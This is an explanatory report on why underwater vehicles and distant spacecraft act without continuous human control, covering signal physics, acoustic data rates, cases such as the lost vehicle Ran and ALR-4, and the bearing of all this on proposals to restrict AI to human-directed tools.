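# Autonomy Under Water and in Space Where Human Control Cannot Be Continuous

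## Tools, autonomy and loss of contact

Uncrewed underwater vehicles and robotic spacecraft do much of their work where nobody can steer them continuously. Seawater blocks most radio signals and carries sound slowly, and messages to distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours to arrive. For decades, engineers have dealt with these limits by planning routes in advance and building machines that can choose some of their own actions. The limits now also matter to the regulation of artificial intelligence, because some proposals would allow AI that people direct but forbid or restrict AI that acts independently across many fields. Such tool-only rules appear to conflict with the use of machines that their operators cannot reach.

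The University of Gothenburg in Sweden lost a machine of this sort, Ran, in January 2024. Ran was torpedo-shaped, about seven metres long, and mapped the underside of floating Antarctic ice. According to the university's technical data page, *Ran*, it had radio, WiFi and satellite links at the surface and an acoustic link with a range of two to three kilometres when submerged. At its cruising speed of 4 knots it could leave that range in less than half an hour, and a dive could last 36 hours. *Swirls and scoops* (Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, 2024) includes maps from Ran's 2022 missions that extend up to 17 kilometres under the Dotson Ice Shelf.

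Staff programmed each route beforehand. They began with dives outside the ice and progressed in stages to dives close beneath it, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. On the last planned dive of the 2024 expedition, Ran did not appear at the meeting point, and searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. The university's announcement mentions Thwaites Glacier, but the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, placed the last mission under Dotson in the account that the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration (ITGC) published. The people on the ship learned that something had gone wrong only when the vehicle failed to turn up, and by then they could not send it a correction.

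NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars receives its messages, but late. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the one-way signal time at about twenty minutes, though at the planet's average distance it would be twelve and a half. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, says this lag rules out "joy-sticking". For 28 years human drivers have instead studied the terrain, set waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan ahead for the rover to carry out. On 10 December 2025 Perseverance covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, and with a forty-minute round trip, it would travel some 65 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply, even if the team on Earth responded immediately.

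### Degrees of control

Continuous control means that a person can see what a machine is doing and correct it at any moment. Examples are flying a toy drone around a garden and piloting a remotely operated submersible, which is usually done through a cable. Under control at intervals, a person sets the mission and decides again at each contact. The owner of a robot lawnmower, for example, marks out the lawn, goes to work, and decides in the evening whether to send it out again. With no control after launch, people make all their decisions before launch. Someone lighting a firework chooses the place and time, and can do nothing more once the fuse has burned down.

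Intermittent control can work over very long distances at sea. In October 2025, Rutgers University and Teledyne Marine launched Redwing, an underwater glider, on an attempt to circle the globe. According to Rutgers's *In a World First, Autonomous Robot Glider to Circle the Globe*, the glider reports by satellite every eight to twelve hours. A Rutgers diagram of the dive cycle shows it surfacing to fix its position, send its data and collect new instructions from its pilot. If it cannot connect, it keeps going. Its designers chose that default on land, and could have had it wait at the surface instead.

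Regular contact also helps when something breaks. Ocean News' *Redwing Takes a Pause in Global Autonomous Journey for Repairs* reports that the crew of a passing research yacht used satellite data and drift forecasts to recover the glider on 19 May 2026. It had minor damage and a heavy coat of mussels. By contrast, Wåhlin compared the search for Ran to looking for a needle in a haystack "without even knowing where the haystack is".

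Where a vehicle falls among these degrees depends on the period considered. The Gothenburg team controlled Ran at intervals over a whole expedition, since people set the route of every dive, but they had no control while it was beyond acoustic range during a dive. NASA's *Workshop on Autonomy for Future SMD Missions* (2023), a summary of a 2017 meeting on the agency's science missions, similarly treats autonomy as "a relative term: from who? for what? and when?"

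A machine can be out of contact without being autonomous. Fong (2018), in the NASA slide deck *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. He distinguishes it from automation, in which a machine follows pre-planned instructions and does not direct itself. According to Fong, most robotic space missions rely on automation. Designers have to add onboard autonomy, the ability to choose actions without a signal from outside. Ran had some autonomy and, within its programmed mission, made its own decisions based on sensor data.

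The US Defense Department draws the same line for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target, even if that person can do nothing more after launch. It calls a weapon autonomous only if, once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Operators may be unable to control either weapon in flight, but the two differ in whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

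### What tool-only limits aim to prevent

Proposals to limit AI to tools are aimed at systems far more capable than a submersible that has lost contact. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to rule out systems that could do roughly all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight. He expects such systems to replace people wholesale and to absorb power rather than grant it to their owners, and he thinks nobody could reliably control them. He would have companies build tools under "meaningful human control" instead.

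Aguirre, a physicist, traces the danger to a combination of autonomy, generality and capability, which he calls intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the range of unrelated kinds of task a system can take on, and capability is competence at those tasks. A system can have plenty of one and little of the others. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable at a single thing. A small language model will talk about almost anything, but it does so badly and takes no action by itself. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.

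The December drives on Mars divided these properties between two systems. On Earth, Claude, a general AI model made by Anthropic, proposed the waypoints from orbital images and slope data that JPL's engineers gave it. Nothing it proposed could move the rover until the engineers had run the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables. On Mars, the rover's own driving software, a far narrower system that could do little except drive, weighed several paths and picked one on its own. The drivers could examine those choices only afterwards, with the kind of animation that appears in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

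Generality matters so much in Aguirre's argument because it makes a system's behaviour harder to foresee. He points out that no human could predict a top chess program's moves, but everyone can predict that it will only play chess. The makers of a general system cannot be certain even of the kinds of things it will do. This matters more when a machine is out of contact, because nobody can step in and the operators depend on knowing beforehand what range of behaviour to expect. Nobody knows what happened to Ran under the ice, and its software may have failed, but the university never had to worry that the vehicle would start doing an entirely different kind of task.

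These properties are harder to separate in engineering than in definition. Aguirre concedes that pushing very hard on one tends to raise the others, so it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He also notes, as a separate difficulty, that a self-driving car has a narrow task but needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough for the road. Vehicles in unexplored places could face similar pressure, since scientists often have no idea what the underside of a glacier looks like until a vehicle gets there. The University of Gothenburg expects Ran's successor in the winter of 2026/27, according to *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, with better navigation, decision-support and safety systems. These fall far short of a general system, but they give the vehicle more onboard judgement than Ran had, and Ran's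 loss is the obvious argument for them.

### Four reasons to put a decision on board

A distant person can take a decision only if the whole exchange finishes before the decision falls due. Mandrake (2019), in *Autonomy for Space Exploration*, a JPL guide to the subject, sets the round-trip delay and the human decision time beside the reaction time that the situation demands. With terms for waiting and for sending data, the condition for leaving a decision with a distant person becomes:

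*w* + *d* + *n*/*b* + *h* ≤ *r*

*w* is the wait until a link exists, and *d* is the signal's round-trip travel time. The person needs to see an amount of data *n*, which the link carries at a rate *b*, and then takes a time *h* to decide. The decision must be made within a time *r*. When the left side exceeds *r*, either the machine must decide or a person must have decided in advance. Each of the four reasons for onboard decisions increases a different term on the left.

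**Signal delay** enlarges *d*. It is the Mars problem, and no engineering removes it, because radio already travels at the speed of light.

**Low data rate** enlarges *n*/*b*. The link is open, but the person sees too little through it or sees it too late. Under water, where sound carries far less data than radio does in air, an operator might be able to send a one-word order in time but have to guess which order to send without a picture. Fong gives this as a reason for autonomy in its own right, because a machine with rich data on board can make some decisions better than a person with the little data that reaches home.

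**Signal denial** occurs when something blocks the signal, as the ice did above Ran, or an opponent jams it. It enlarges *w*, sometimes without limit. A planner can allow for delay because it is predictable, but during denial nobody may know when contact will return, so the machine needs a rule for what to do without it, such as Redwing's rule of carrying on. Militaries are interested in autonomous weapons largely because of this problem. The Congressional Research Service notes a belief that such weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may not work.

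**Events too fast for a person** are a problem of *h*. An airbag has to inflate within a fraction of a second of a collision, and the driver, though sitting right behind it, could not give the order in time even if the other terms were zero. A better link or a nearer operator can ease delay, data rate and denial, at least in part, but cannot help here. Events this fast are as common in cars and factories as in orbit, so an argument from speed alone supports fast automatic reactions everywhere and gives no reason to treat the sea or space as special.

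On the right-hand side of the condition, *r* is partly a matter of choice. A rover can stop and, in most places, wait safely until the next day for its drivers to assess the situation, but a helicopter cannot hover over Mars for forty minutes while someone decides its next move. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares the timescale of communication with that of events around or inside the spacecraft, and concludes that rotorcraft flight on other planets has to rely on local control. The same paper explains that earlier missions needed so little autonomy because their operators could predict what the spacecraft would meet and decide what to do before it arrived. This becomes harder as missions enter places that nobody has seen.

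Only some of the six circumstances in which Fong says autonomy "is needed" match the reasons above. The others are lower cost, better performance, a simpler and more robust system, and freedom from the uneven skill of human operators. Those are good reasons to want autonomy, but they don't make it necessary, because a mission could still fly without those benefits, at greater expense or with worse results.

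### The claim that the sea and space need an exemption

An article in The Space Review, an online publication on spaceflight, argues for autonomy in satellites under threat. It accepts that a human can be kept in the loop for weapons on land, at sea and in the air, but argues that in orbit a moment comes when "real-time human control becomes physically impossible". The same may be true at sea, where operators have lost vehicles under ice shelves. The more general claim is that autonomy is unavoidable in the deep sea and space, so limits on AI must exempt them.

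The word "unavoidable" applies only once someone has decided to go ahead with the mission. Wåhlin and her colleagues chose to send Ran under the ice because they judged the measurements worth the risk, and she said afterwards that they had known being lost there was a likely end for the vehicle. For a satellite already in orbit, someone made that choice earlier.

If the mission does go ahead, the claim depends on four conditions. First, contact must fail, or come too late, for decisions that matter, and Ran and Perseverance show that this happens. Second, those decisions must be ones that can't wait for the next contact and can't be handled by mission limits, meaning bounds that people set beforehand on targets, area, duration and number of actions. This will vary by decision, since avoiding a boulder has little in common with choosing a target. Third, the machine making the decisions must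 need the kind of autonomy that tool-only limits restrict, which is independence combined with generality. The rover's driving software is evidence against that, at least for driving. Fourth, the rule in question must apply to the machine. If a limit already permits narrow systems, exempting the whole domain would do nothing for Ran, and it would permit general systems that neither the ice nor the distance to Mars had made necessary.

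## How much can be sent through seawater

Through a cable, an operator can watch live video from a submersible and steer it by hand. Without one, across a few kilometres of open water, the operator can usually get a line of text and perhaps, after some minutes, a photograph. Across an ocean, four or five characters a second is a good result. How much a person can still decide depends on how much can be sent, which is limited mostly by the way radio and sound travel through salt water.

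### Why radio fades

Seawater conducts electricity because the salt in it separates into charged ions of sodium and chlorine. A radio wave drives these ions back and forth, and the current they form turns the wave's energy into heat. Physicists describe how fast this happens with the skin depth, which *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017) defines as the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value. In a good conductor it is

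δ = 1/√(π*f*μσ)

where *f* is the frequency in hertz, μ is the magnetic permeability (for seawater, practically that of empty space) and σ is the conductivity. *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* (2021) gives 4 siemens per metre as the usual average for seawater, and with that value the formula becomes

δ ≈ 252/√*f* metres.

At 76 hertz, a frequency the US Navy once used to reach its submarines, the skin depth is 29 metres. At 20 kilohertz, in the band of today's naval broadcasts, it is 1.8 metres. At around 1.6 gigahertz, which some satellite telephones use, the formula gives 6 millimetres. The formula is less exact at such high frequencies because conduction no longer dominates, but a fuller calculation still gives only about a centimetre. Ten metres down, the 76-hertz signal retains 71 per cent of its amplitude and the 20-kilohertz signal 0.4 per cent.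 The satellite signal would have to cross about a thousand skin depths to get that far, and would be too weak for any receiver to detect.

The conductivity of seawater varies a little. *Investigation on Radio Wave Propagation in Shallow Seawater* (2016) takes it as 5 siemens per metre, which makes every skin depth about a tenth shorter than at 4 siemens per metre. Frequency is a bigger obstacle, because skin depth is inversely proportional to its square root. Reaching ten times deeper requires a frequency a hundred times lower, and low frequencies carry little data.

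The 2017 textbook treats one skin depth as the limit of reception, which would confine a submarine ten metres down to frequencies below about 630 hertz. Navies exceed this limit by transmitting at very high power. At 20 metres, or eleven skin depths, a 20-kilohertz signal retains less than a billionth of its power, yet submarines receive such broadcasts at depths of 10 to 40 metres.

Radio signals can also avoid most of the water. If two divers are a kilometre apart and two metres down, the signal can rise to the surface, travel through the air and come back down, losing far less than it would on the direct path. Signals can similarly travel along the seabed, which conducts less well than the water above it. In the simulations of the 2021 surface-wave paper, a 10-kilohertz signal following a sandy bottom could support communication over about 500 metres, but this does not establish that a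 real link would work. *Transmission of high-definition video signals underwater using surface electromagnetic waves* (2022) reports sending live video in a pool with 0.2 per cent salt, about a seventeenth of the sea's salinity. With a 10-watt transmitter, the same method should reach at least 8 metres in seawater, which would suit a vehicle beside its docking station.

### Orders that travel one way

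For deep submarines, the remaining option is radio at the lowest frequencies. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy ran two linked stations in Wisconsin and Michigan at 76 hertz. They fed 2.6 megawatts into 135 kilometres of antenna line and radiated about eight watts, enough to reach submarines at their normal depth over roughly half the world. Sending a code group of three letters reportedly took 15 minutes, or just under one bit a minute. The Navy therefore used the system to send a short code telling a particular boat to come up near the surface, where it could receive its orders over a faster link.

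Very low frequency stations, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, are much faster, sending up to about 300 bits, or 37 characters, per second. A written order arrives quickly, but the band is too narrow for speech. The submarine must also stay within a few tens of metres of the surface or trail an antenna at that depth.

A submarine cannot reply over either system because it cannot carry a large enough antenna. A transmitting antenna works efficiently only if its size is a fair fraction of the wavelength, which in air is 15 kilometres at 20 kilohertz and nearly 4,000 kilometres at 76 hertz. The US Navy's very low frequency station at Cutler, Maine, has an antenna array 2 kilometres across. A submarine can receive well enough with a long trailing wire, because natural radio noise is so strong in these bands that a bigger antenna would collect more noise along with more signal.

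An operator ashore could use such a broadcast to recall an uncrewed vehicle or cancel its mission, as long as the vehicle was listening near the surface. The operator could not see what the vehicle was doing or learn whether it had received the order, so a broadcast cannot provide continuous control.

### Sound and the shrinking band

Seawater's conductivity severely weakens radio signals but has little effect on sound, which is a pressure wave. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), a survey of the field, sound is the only wireless method that works under water over distances beyond about 100 metres. Sound also suffers losses, which increase steeply with frequency.

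Lucani, Stojanovic and Médard (2008), in *On the Relationship between Transmission Power and Capacity*, model the loss in two parts. As sound spreads out, its power thins. If it spread equally in all directions, the power would fall with the square of the distance, and if the surface and seabed confined it to a flat layer, it would fall in simple proportion. Engineers usually take a value in between, an exponent of 1.5. The water also absorbs some of the sound as it goes. In decibels, where every 10 means a tenfold loss of power, the total is

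loss = 15 log₁₀(distance in metres) + α × (distance in kilometres)

and the absorption α, in decibels per kilometre, comes from a formula that Thorp fitted to measurements, with *f* in kilohertz:

α = 0.11*f*²/(1 + *f*²) + 44*f*²/(4100 + *f*²) + 0.000275*f*² + 0.003

The first two terms correspond roughly to energy that the sound loses in disturbing dissolved boric acid and magnesium sulphate, and the third to the viscosity of the water itself. Lucani and colleagues use this version for frequencies above a few hundred hertz. It gives these absorption losses:

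| Frequency | Over 1 km | Over 10 km | Over 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 0.07 dB | 0.7 dB | 6.9 dB |
| 10 kHz | 1.2 dB | 12 dB | 119 dB |
| 100 kHz | 34 dB | 341 dB | 3,407 dB |

Spreading causes a loss of 45 decibels at 1 kilometre, 60 at 10 and 75 at 100, whatever the frequency. After 100 kilometres, absorption leaves a 1-kilohertz tone with about a fifth of the power that would remain after spreading alone, and a 10-kilohertz tone with about a trillionth. At 100 kilohertz, absorption cuts the power by a factor of 10³⁴ within 10 kilometres, which no transmitter can make up.

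Seawater absorbs low frequencies least, but the sea is also noisiest there. Turbulence, shipping, waves and the thermal motion of the water all contribute noise, and *Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Lucani, Médard and Stojanovic, 2008) approximates the total as falling by 18 decibels for each tenfold increase in frequency, up to 100 kilohertz. Each distance therefore has a best frequency that balances absorption against noise. Combining that slope with Thorp's absorption formula gives about 21 kilohertz for a 1-kilometre link, 6 kilohertz for 10 kilometres and 1 kilohertz for 100 kilometres.

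The usable band gets narrower as its frequency falls, since a band centred on 1 kilohertz cannot be many kilohertz wide. *A Survey on Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (Sharif-Yazd, Khosravi and Moghimi, 2017) lists 20 to 50 kilohertz of bandwidth at ranges from 100 metres to 1 kilometre, about 10 kilohertz out to 10 kilometres, 2 to 5 kilohertz out to 100 kilometres, and less than 1 kilohertz at 1,000 kilometres. A stronger transmitter does not help much, because on a link with a good signal, doubling the power adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth, or roughly 1,000 bits per second on a 1-kilohertz band.

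Links at sea fall short even of these limits, for two further reasons. First, sound bounces off the surface and the bottom and bends as temperature and pressure change, so each signal arrives several times, with echoes spread over tens of milliseconds in shallow water. At 1,000 bits per second a bit lasts one millisecond, so each bit arrives on top of the echoes of dozens sent before it. Second, a vehicle moving at a few metres per second shifts the pitch of its signal by about one part in a thousand, several thousand times the shift on a car radio at motorway speed, and the receiver has to track the change as it happens.

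A transmitter could adapt to the echoes if it had current information about them, but their pattern can change within a second and the receiver's report may take several seconds to come back. *Transmit Beamforming for High-Rate Underwater Acoustic Communications* (2026) proposes aiming the sound along chosen angles instead, which tolerates late reports. On recordings from two sea experiments, the method produced no bit errors in the cases tested. It makes better use of the band but does not widen it.

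### How long the message takes

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air. An acoustic message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, 67 seconds to cover 100 kilometres and just over 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. A message to a vehicle on the far side of a sea basin can therefore take almost as long as a radio signal to the Perseverance rover when Mars is at its average distance from Earth.

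Waiting for a reply doubles the delay, which better modems cannot shorten. At 4 knots, Ran's cruising speed, a vehicle 10 kilometres away travels 27 metres while a question and its answer cross the water. At 100 kilometres it travels about 270 metres, and at 1,000 kilometres it travels 2.7 kilometres.

### Data rates measured at sea

Published data rates include both one-off records and the rates of modems that teams take to sea, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or more at the same distance. To compare these rates, suppose that a status line with position, depth, battery level and any fault takes 50 characters (400 bits), a compressed photograph takes 50 kilobytes (400,000 bits), and usable live video needs a steady 1 million bits per second.

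At ranges under about 100 metres, light carries data fastest. TechPlugged's *Kyocera Demonstrates 5.2Gbps Underwater Optical Communication in Lab Tests* reports that Kyocera, the Japanese electronics company, reached 5.2 gigabits per second in a freshwater laboratory, after an August 2025 trial off Numazu in Japan reached 750 megabits per second. The rate at sea was about a seventh of the laboratory rate, which is a reason to discount laboratory figures. The coverage describes both tests only as short-range.

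Sound can carry video for a few hundred metres. Converge Digest reported that in 2022 NTT DOCOMO and NTT Communications sent 1 megabit per second over 300 metres in water 30 metres deep. The two companies used the same technology to build a remotely operated vehicle that needs no cable. They intended it for underwater construction and fisheries, where the operator can stay close.

Between 1 and 10 kilometres, vertical links carry data much faster than horizontal ones because fewer echoes interfere. The modem in *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026), which its developers tested at several lakes and coastal sites, sends 1,000 bits per second and works stably out to 5.5 kilometres. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) sent 100 bits per second and needed around five seconds between transmissions. In November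 2025 JAMSTEC, Japan's marine research agency, sent sonar images at up to 58,000 bits per second from its vehicle Urashima 8000, about 7,000 metres down in the Japan Trench, to the ship above.

JAMSTEC's *Successful real-time Transmission of Sonar Images via High-speed Acoustic Communication* (2026) describes the effect of receiving sonar images during a dive. Earlier links carried only the vehicle's position, battery level, speed and attitude, so researchers had to recover the vehicle to see what it had recorded and relaunch it for another pass. Reduced-resolution images sent during the dive let people on the ship make out metal structures two to five metres high, which they later identified as equipment from earlier drilling expeditions. They can now change the survey route while the vehicle is still on the bottom.

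There are fewer results at longer range. Xiamen University, working with a unit of the Chinese military, sent 4,000 bits per second over 30 kilometres, according to 3DTested's *Chinese researchers boast of a world record underwater wireless transmission range*, which repeats a newspaper's account of the claim. The longest link in this report's sources comes from a trial reported in 2001 and cited in *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025). The trial sent 37.5 bits per second over 3,250 kilometres, from southern California to the Hawaiian Islands, by combining the signals from 20 hydrophones. Sound would have taken 36 minutes to travel that far.

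| Link | Bits per second | Status line | Photograph | Live video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Hawaii, 3,250 km | 37.5 | 11 s | 3 hours | No |
| Field modem, 21–31 kHz | 100 | 4 s | 67 min | No |
| Field modem, up to 5.5 km | 1,000 | 0.4 s | 7 min | No |
| Xiamen claim, 30 km | 4,000 | 0.1 s | 100 s | No |
| Urashima 8000, 7 km upward | 58,000 | Under 0.01 s | 7 s | No |
| NTT trial, 300 m | 1,000,000 | Under 0.01 s | 0.4 s | Just |
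| Kyocera light link at sea, short range | 750,000,000 | Under 0.01 s | Under 0.01 s | Yes |

The times cover sending alone, and travel time comes on top.

Engineers often compare links by multiplying the rate by the distance. The Xiamen claim and the Pacific trial both come to about 120 kilobit-kilometres per second, though one covers a hundred times the distance of the other. Urashima's link reaches about 400, and the 2026 beamforming paper cites a 2021 result of more than 600 from a lander at full ocean depth, also sending upward. The ordinary field modem reaches only 5.5. The 2024 survey is optimistic by the same measure, since it lists about 10,000 bits per second for any distance between 5 and 100 kilometres.

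Underwater links have become faster partly by covering shorter distances. Sharif-Yazd and colleagues list a 1984 link that carried 1,200 bits per second over 3 kilometres and a 2010 link that carried 120,000 bits per second over 620 metres. The 2010 link was a hundred times faster, but it used 16 times the bandwidth, which a longer path would not have allowed. Better signalling accounts for the remaining factor of six.

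### Ways to restore contact

A vehicle that cannot communicate from its current position can move, send something to the surface, or use equipment installed in advance.

Surfacing gives a vehicle the full speed of satellite radio, and gliders such as Redwing surface as part of their normal motion. For a vehicle working at depth, surfacing uses a lot of time and battery. Even at a metre per second, Urashima 8000 would need almost two hours each way to travel between 7,000 metres and the surface, using battery time that JAMSTEC would rather spend near the seabed. A vehicle under an ice shelf cannot surface until it has come out. Military operators also object to surfacing because an antenna above the water can show up on radar and a transmission reveals the vehicle's position to anyone listening.

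A buoy on a cable lets the vehicle stay deeper. On the surface, the buoy can use ordinary radio in both directions, and a few metres down it can still receive very low frequency broadcasts. The cable limits how deep the vehicle can go, and an enemy may spot the buoy. Submarines can also release a buoy and leave. One commercial model can be released from depths of up to 150 metres. It holds a voice message of up to two minutes, waits for a set time of up to 99 hours, transmits and then sinks itself. The wait gives the submarine time to get away before anyone can detect the signal, but it also makes the message older, and the submarine cannot receive a reply through the buoy.

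Relay vehicles shorten the distance that sound has to cover. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial off La Spezia, Italy, in November 2025, in which one vehicle served as a surface buoy with a modem while two others worked below. The submerged pair also searched for the depth where sound travelled slowest, because sound bends towards such a layer and stays in it over long distances. Staying at that depth improves the link, but the vehicles may need to work elsewhere.

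Long chains of relays soon become impractical. With the modem that reaches 5.5 kilometres, a 100-kilometre link takes nineteen hops and eighteen relays. Each relay has to receive a message before passing it on, and a full 200-byte packet takes 1.9 seconds to send, so the nineteen hops add 36 seconds to the 67 that sound takes to travel the distance. Someone has to place all eighteen relays, power them and hold them in position, and the link still carries at most 1,000 bits per second. Sharing the water among many nodes reduces the rate further. Giving each pair of nodes in a 50-node network its own channel would require 1,225 channels, and Sharif-Yazd and colleagues calculate that a total of 100,000 bits per second would then leave each channel with less than 100.

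Crowding may be less of a problem than that example suggests, because few networks need every node to communicate with every other. In *Capacity Scaling Laws for Underwater Networks*, Lucani, Médard and Stojanovic (2009) find that the upper limit on traffic for each pair hardly changes until there are about 100 nodes per square kilometre, though it eventually falls towards zero as more are added. A chain of relays would be far less dense than that.

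Cables solve almost all of these problems while the vehicle stays attached. Light or electricity crosses a cable in microseconds and can easily carry video, which is why operators of inspection submersibles use cables despite their drawbacks. According to *Underwater acoustic communications* (2025), cables limit manoeuvre and can weigh tons. A tethered vehicle also can't go farther from its ship or station than the cable reaches. Alternatively, the cable can run to a fixed station on the seabed that communicates with nearby vehicles by sound. Sharif-Yazd and colleagues describe wired networks in deep places as very expensive and in some cases technically impossible.

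Light suits vehicles that can return to a meeting point. At 750 megabits per second, a vehicle could transfer a gigabyte of images in 11 seconds. The same transfer would take 38 hours over Urashima's acoustic link and about 93 days over the 1,000-bit-per-second modem. But the vehicle must first come within short range of a dock or another vehicle, so its operators have to wait for that meeting to get the data. They cannot use light to follow events 10 kilometres away as they happen.

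### What a person can still do at each range

Suppose a vehicle 5.5 kilometres away sends its operator a status line over the 1,000-bit modem, and the operator thinks for ten seconds before replying with an order of the same length. The exchange takes about 19 seconds, and at 4 knots the vehicle travels nearly 40 metres in that time. The operator can order a new course or call off the mission, but cannot steer round a rock that the vehicle's sonar detected 30 metres ahead. If the operator needs to see a photograph first, the exchange takes more than eight minutes and the vehicle covers a kilometre. A vehicle that can hover could wait for the answer, but torpedo-shaped ones such as Ran have to keep moving to steer.

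| Distance and link | Shortest wait for a reply | What the operator sees | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a cable, or within about 100 m by light | A few thousandths of a second or less | Live video | Continuous |
| About 300 m by sound | 0.4 s | Basic live video in good conditions | Continuous for slow vehicles |
| 1–10 km by sound | 1.3–13 s | Status lines, and images in seconds from directly below or minutes along the seabed | Follow the mission, approve or change the next step, abort |
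| 10–100 km by sound | 13 s to 2 min 13 s | Short messages, occasionally an image | Change the plan, recall |
| Beyond 100 km by sound | Over 2 min, and 22 min at 1,000 km | A few characters a second, where large receivers exist | Simple orders, if the vehicle can hear them |
| Very low frequency radio, near the surface | No reply | Nothing | One-way orders |
| No link until surfacing or docking | Hours or longer | Nothing until then | Control at intervals |

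The distances are best treated as favourable cases. According to the 2025 overview, a modem's range depends on its power and frequency, surface and water conditions, depth and the kind of seabed, so a link that works at 5 kilometres one day may fail the next. The row for 1 to 10 kilometres matters most for the claim that underwater work forces machines to act alone, because at those distances a person can still look at what a vehicle has found, decide what it should do next and stop it, while the vehicle avoids obstacles on its own.

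Operators can also give up contact by choice. Any hydrophone within range can pick up an acoustic modem transmitting at 30 watts, so a navy that wants a vehicle to stay hidden may order it to keep silent even where the link would work. The person is then out of the decision for the sake of secrecy, which the navy could weigh against the value of hearing from the vehicle.

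## What an underwater vehicle decides when out of contact

In May and June 2022 the UK's National Oceanography Centre (NOC) sent an uncrewed vehicle from Plymouth to the edge of the continental shelf south of Ireland and back, about 2,000 kilometres in five weeks. No ship accompanied it after the first day, and it had no link to shore while submerged. *Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists every set of orders the operators sent and describes what went wrong, so readers can tell which decisions the vehicle made and which people made.

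The vehicle, ALR-4, is 3.6 metres long and cruises at 0.45 to 0.9 metres per second, slower than most people walk. It received 54 sets of orders, which NOC calls missions, about one every fifteen hours. Between orders, it steered, kept its depth and checked for faults by itself.

### From the plan to the next orders

NOC's operators drew each route on a map, and their software turned it into a script, a list of manoeuvres such as going to a waypoint, following a track or circling at a set depth. The operators kept the vehicle away from fishing grounds and chose surfacing points far from shipping lanes, since it drifts on the surface. They also ran the 43 most complex missions in a simulator, which revealed incorrect time limits.

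When a ship is present, an underwater vehicle usually needs a person's permission to dive. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes a typical launch, in which the vehicle moves to a safe distance and waits for an operator's command to dive. While it stays within acoustic range, the operator can send it new waypoints and receive basic diagnostics. ALR-4 started with a short surface run and then a submerged square, 250 metres a side, to calibrate its compass. Staff on a research vessel supervised these steps and then passed control to colleagues in Southampton.

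Satellite positioning does not work under water, so the vehicle estimates where it is by dead reckoning. It starts from its last known position and adds up its movements:

position = last fix + sum of (velocity × time step)

ALR-4 took its direction from a magnetic compass and its speed from a Doppler instrument, which bounces sound off the seabed and measures the change in pitch. Errors in either one accumulate. A compass error of angle ε puts the vehicle to one side of its target by the distance travelled times sin ε, or 17 metres per kilometre for each degree. On its first long leg, ALR-4 covered 35 kilometres and surfaced within 350 metres of the target. A compass error of 0.6 degrees would be enough to explain that miss.

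The Doppler instrument worked reliably only within about 150 metres of the seabed. Higher up, a vehicle can measure its speed through the water but not the movement of the water itself. An undetected current of 0.1 metres per second would carry it 8.6 kilometres off course in a day. Close to the seabed, the instrument detects the current and the software can correct for it. Off the coast of Cornwall, tidal currents changed ALR-4's speed over the ground from 0.35 to 1.05 metres per second, yet it stayed within 50 metres of its planned track. Engineers are also developing terrain-aided navigation, in which a vehicle compares the depths it measures with a map of the seabed.

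Scripted manoeuvres normally pass through obstacle avoidance before they reach the steering. On NOC's vehicles, a software module checks each manoeuvre against safety limits and sensor readings, and changes it if necessary. ALR-4 had no forward-looking sensor on this trip, so the operators did part of that job beforehand. Because they expected the vehicle to fly too high when following a slope down and too low when following it up, they set its height above the seabed at 85 metres for the descent to the 650-metre contour and 110 metres for the first part of the climb back.

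The software handles faults by rules that people set before launch. Each device reports its own condition, and a health monitor passes serious problems to the program that runs the mission, which can respond in three ways, called Surface, Stop and Abort, depending on the report. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019), an account of a European research training network, describes work on machine learning that would recognise faulty parts and unexpected behaviour, since a vehicle can't choose the right response if it has misjudged its situation.

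ALR-4 surfaced every 12 to 24 hours, took a satellite fix that corrected its accumulated navigation error, and sent a reduced version of its data. The operators could then check its health, look at the measurements and send it another mission. They needed these contacts more than they had expected.

### Two failures in five weeks

The compass caused the first serious problem. The operators tried to recalibrate the compass west of the Isles of Scilly, but did not give the vehicle enough time to reach the waypoint. A software bug then applied bad calibration values. A second attempt appeared to succeed, so they sent ALR-4 on a leg of nearly 90 kilometres to the south, but it surfaced close to where it had started.

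Nobody on shore could have noticed this while the vehicle was submerged, and its own estimate of its position depended on the faulty compass. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026), a review of the field, describes a general pattern in which a wrong estimate distorts the plan, the error spreads to other parts of the system, and the damage grows with the length of the mission. Here a satellite fix and human intervention stopped that process. The operators ran a short test, rebooted the vehicle remotely to restore the Plymouth calibration, and tested it again. They then split the failed leg into three missions of 25, 25 and 38 kilometres so they could check the vehicle's position along the way.

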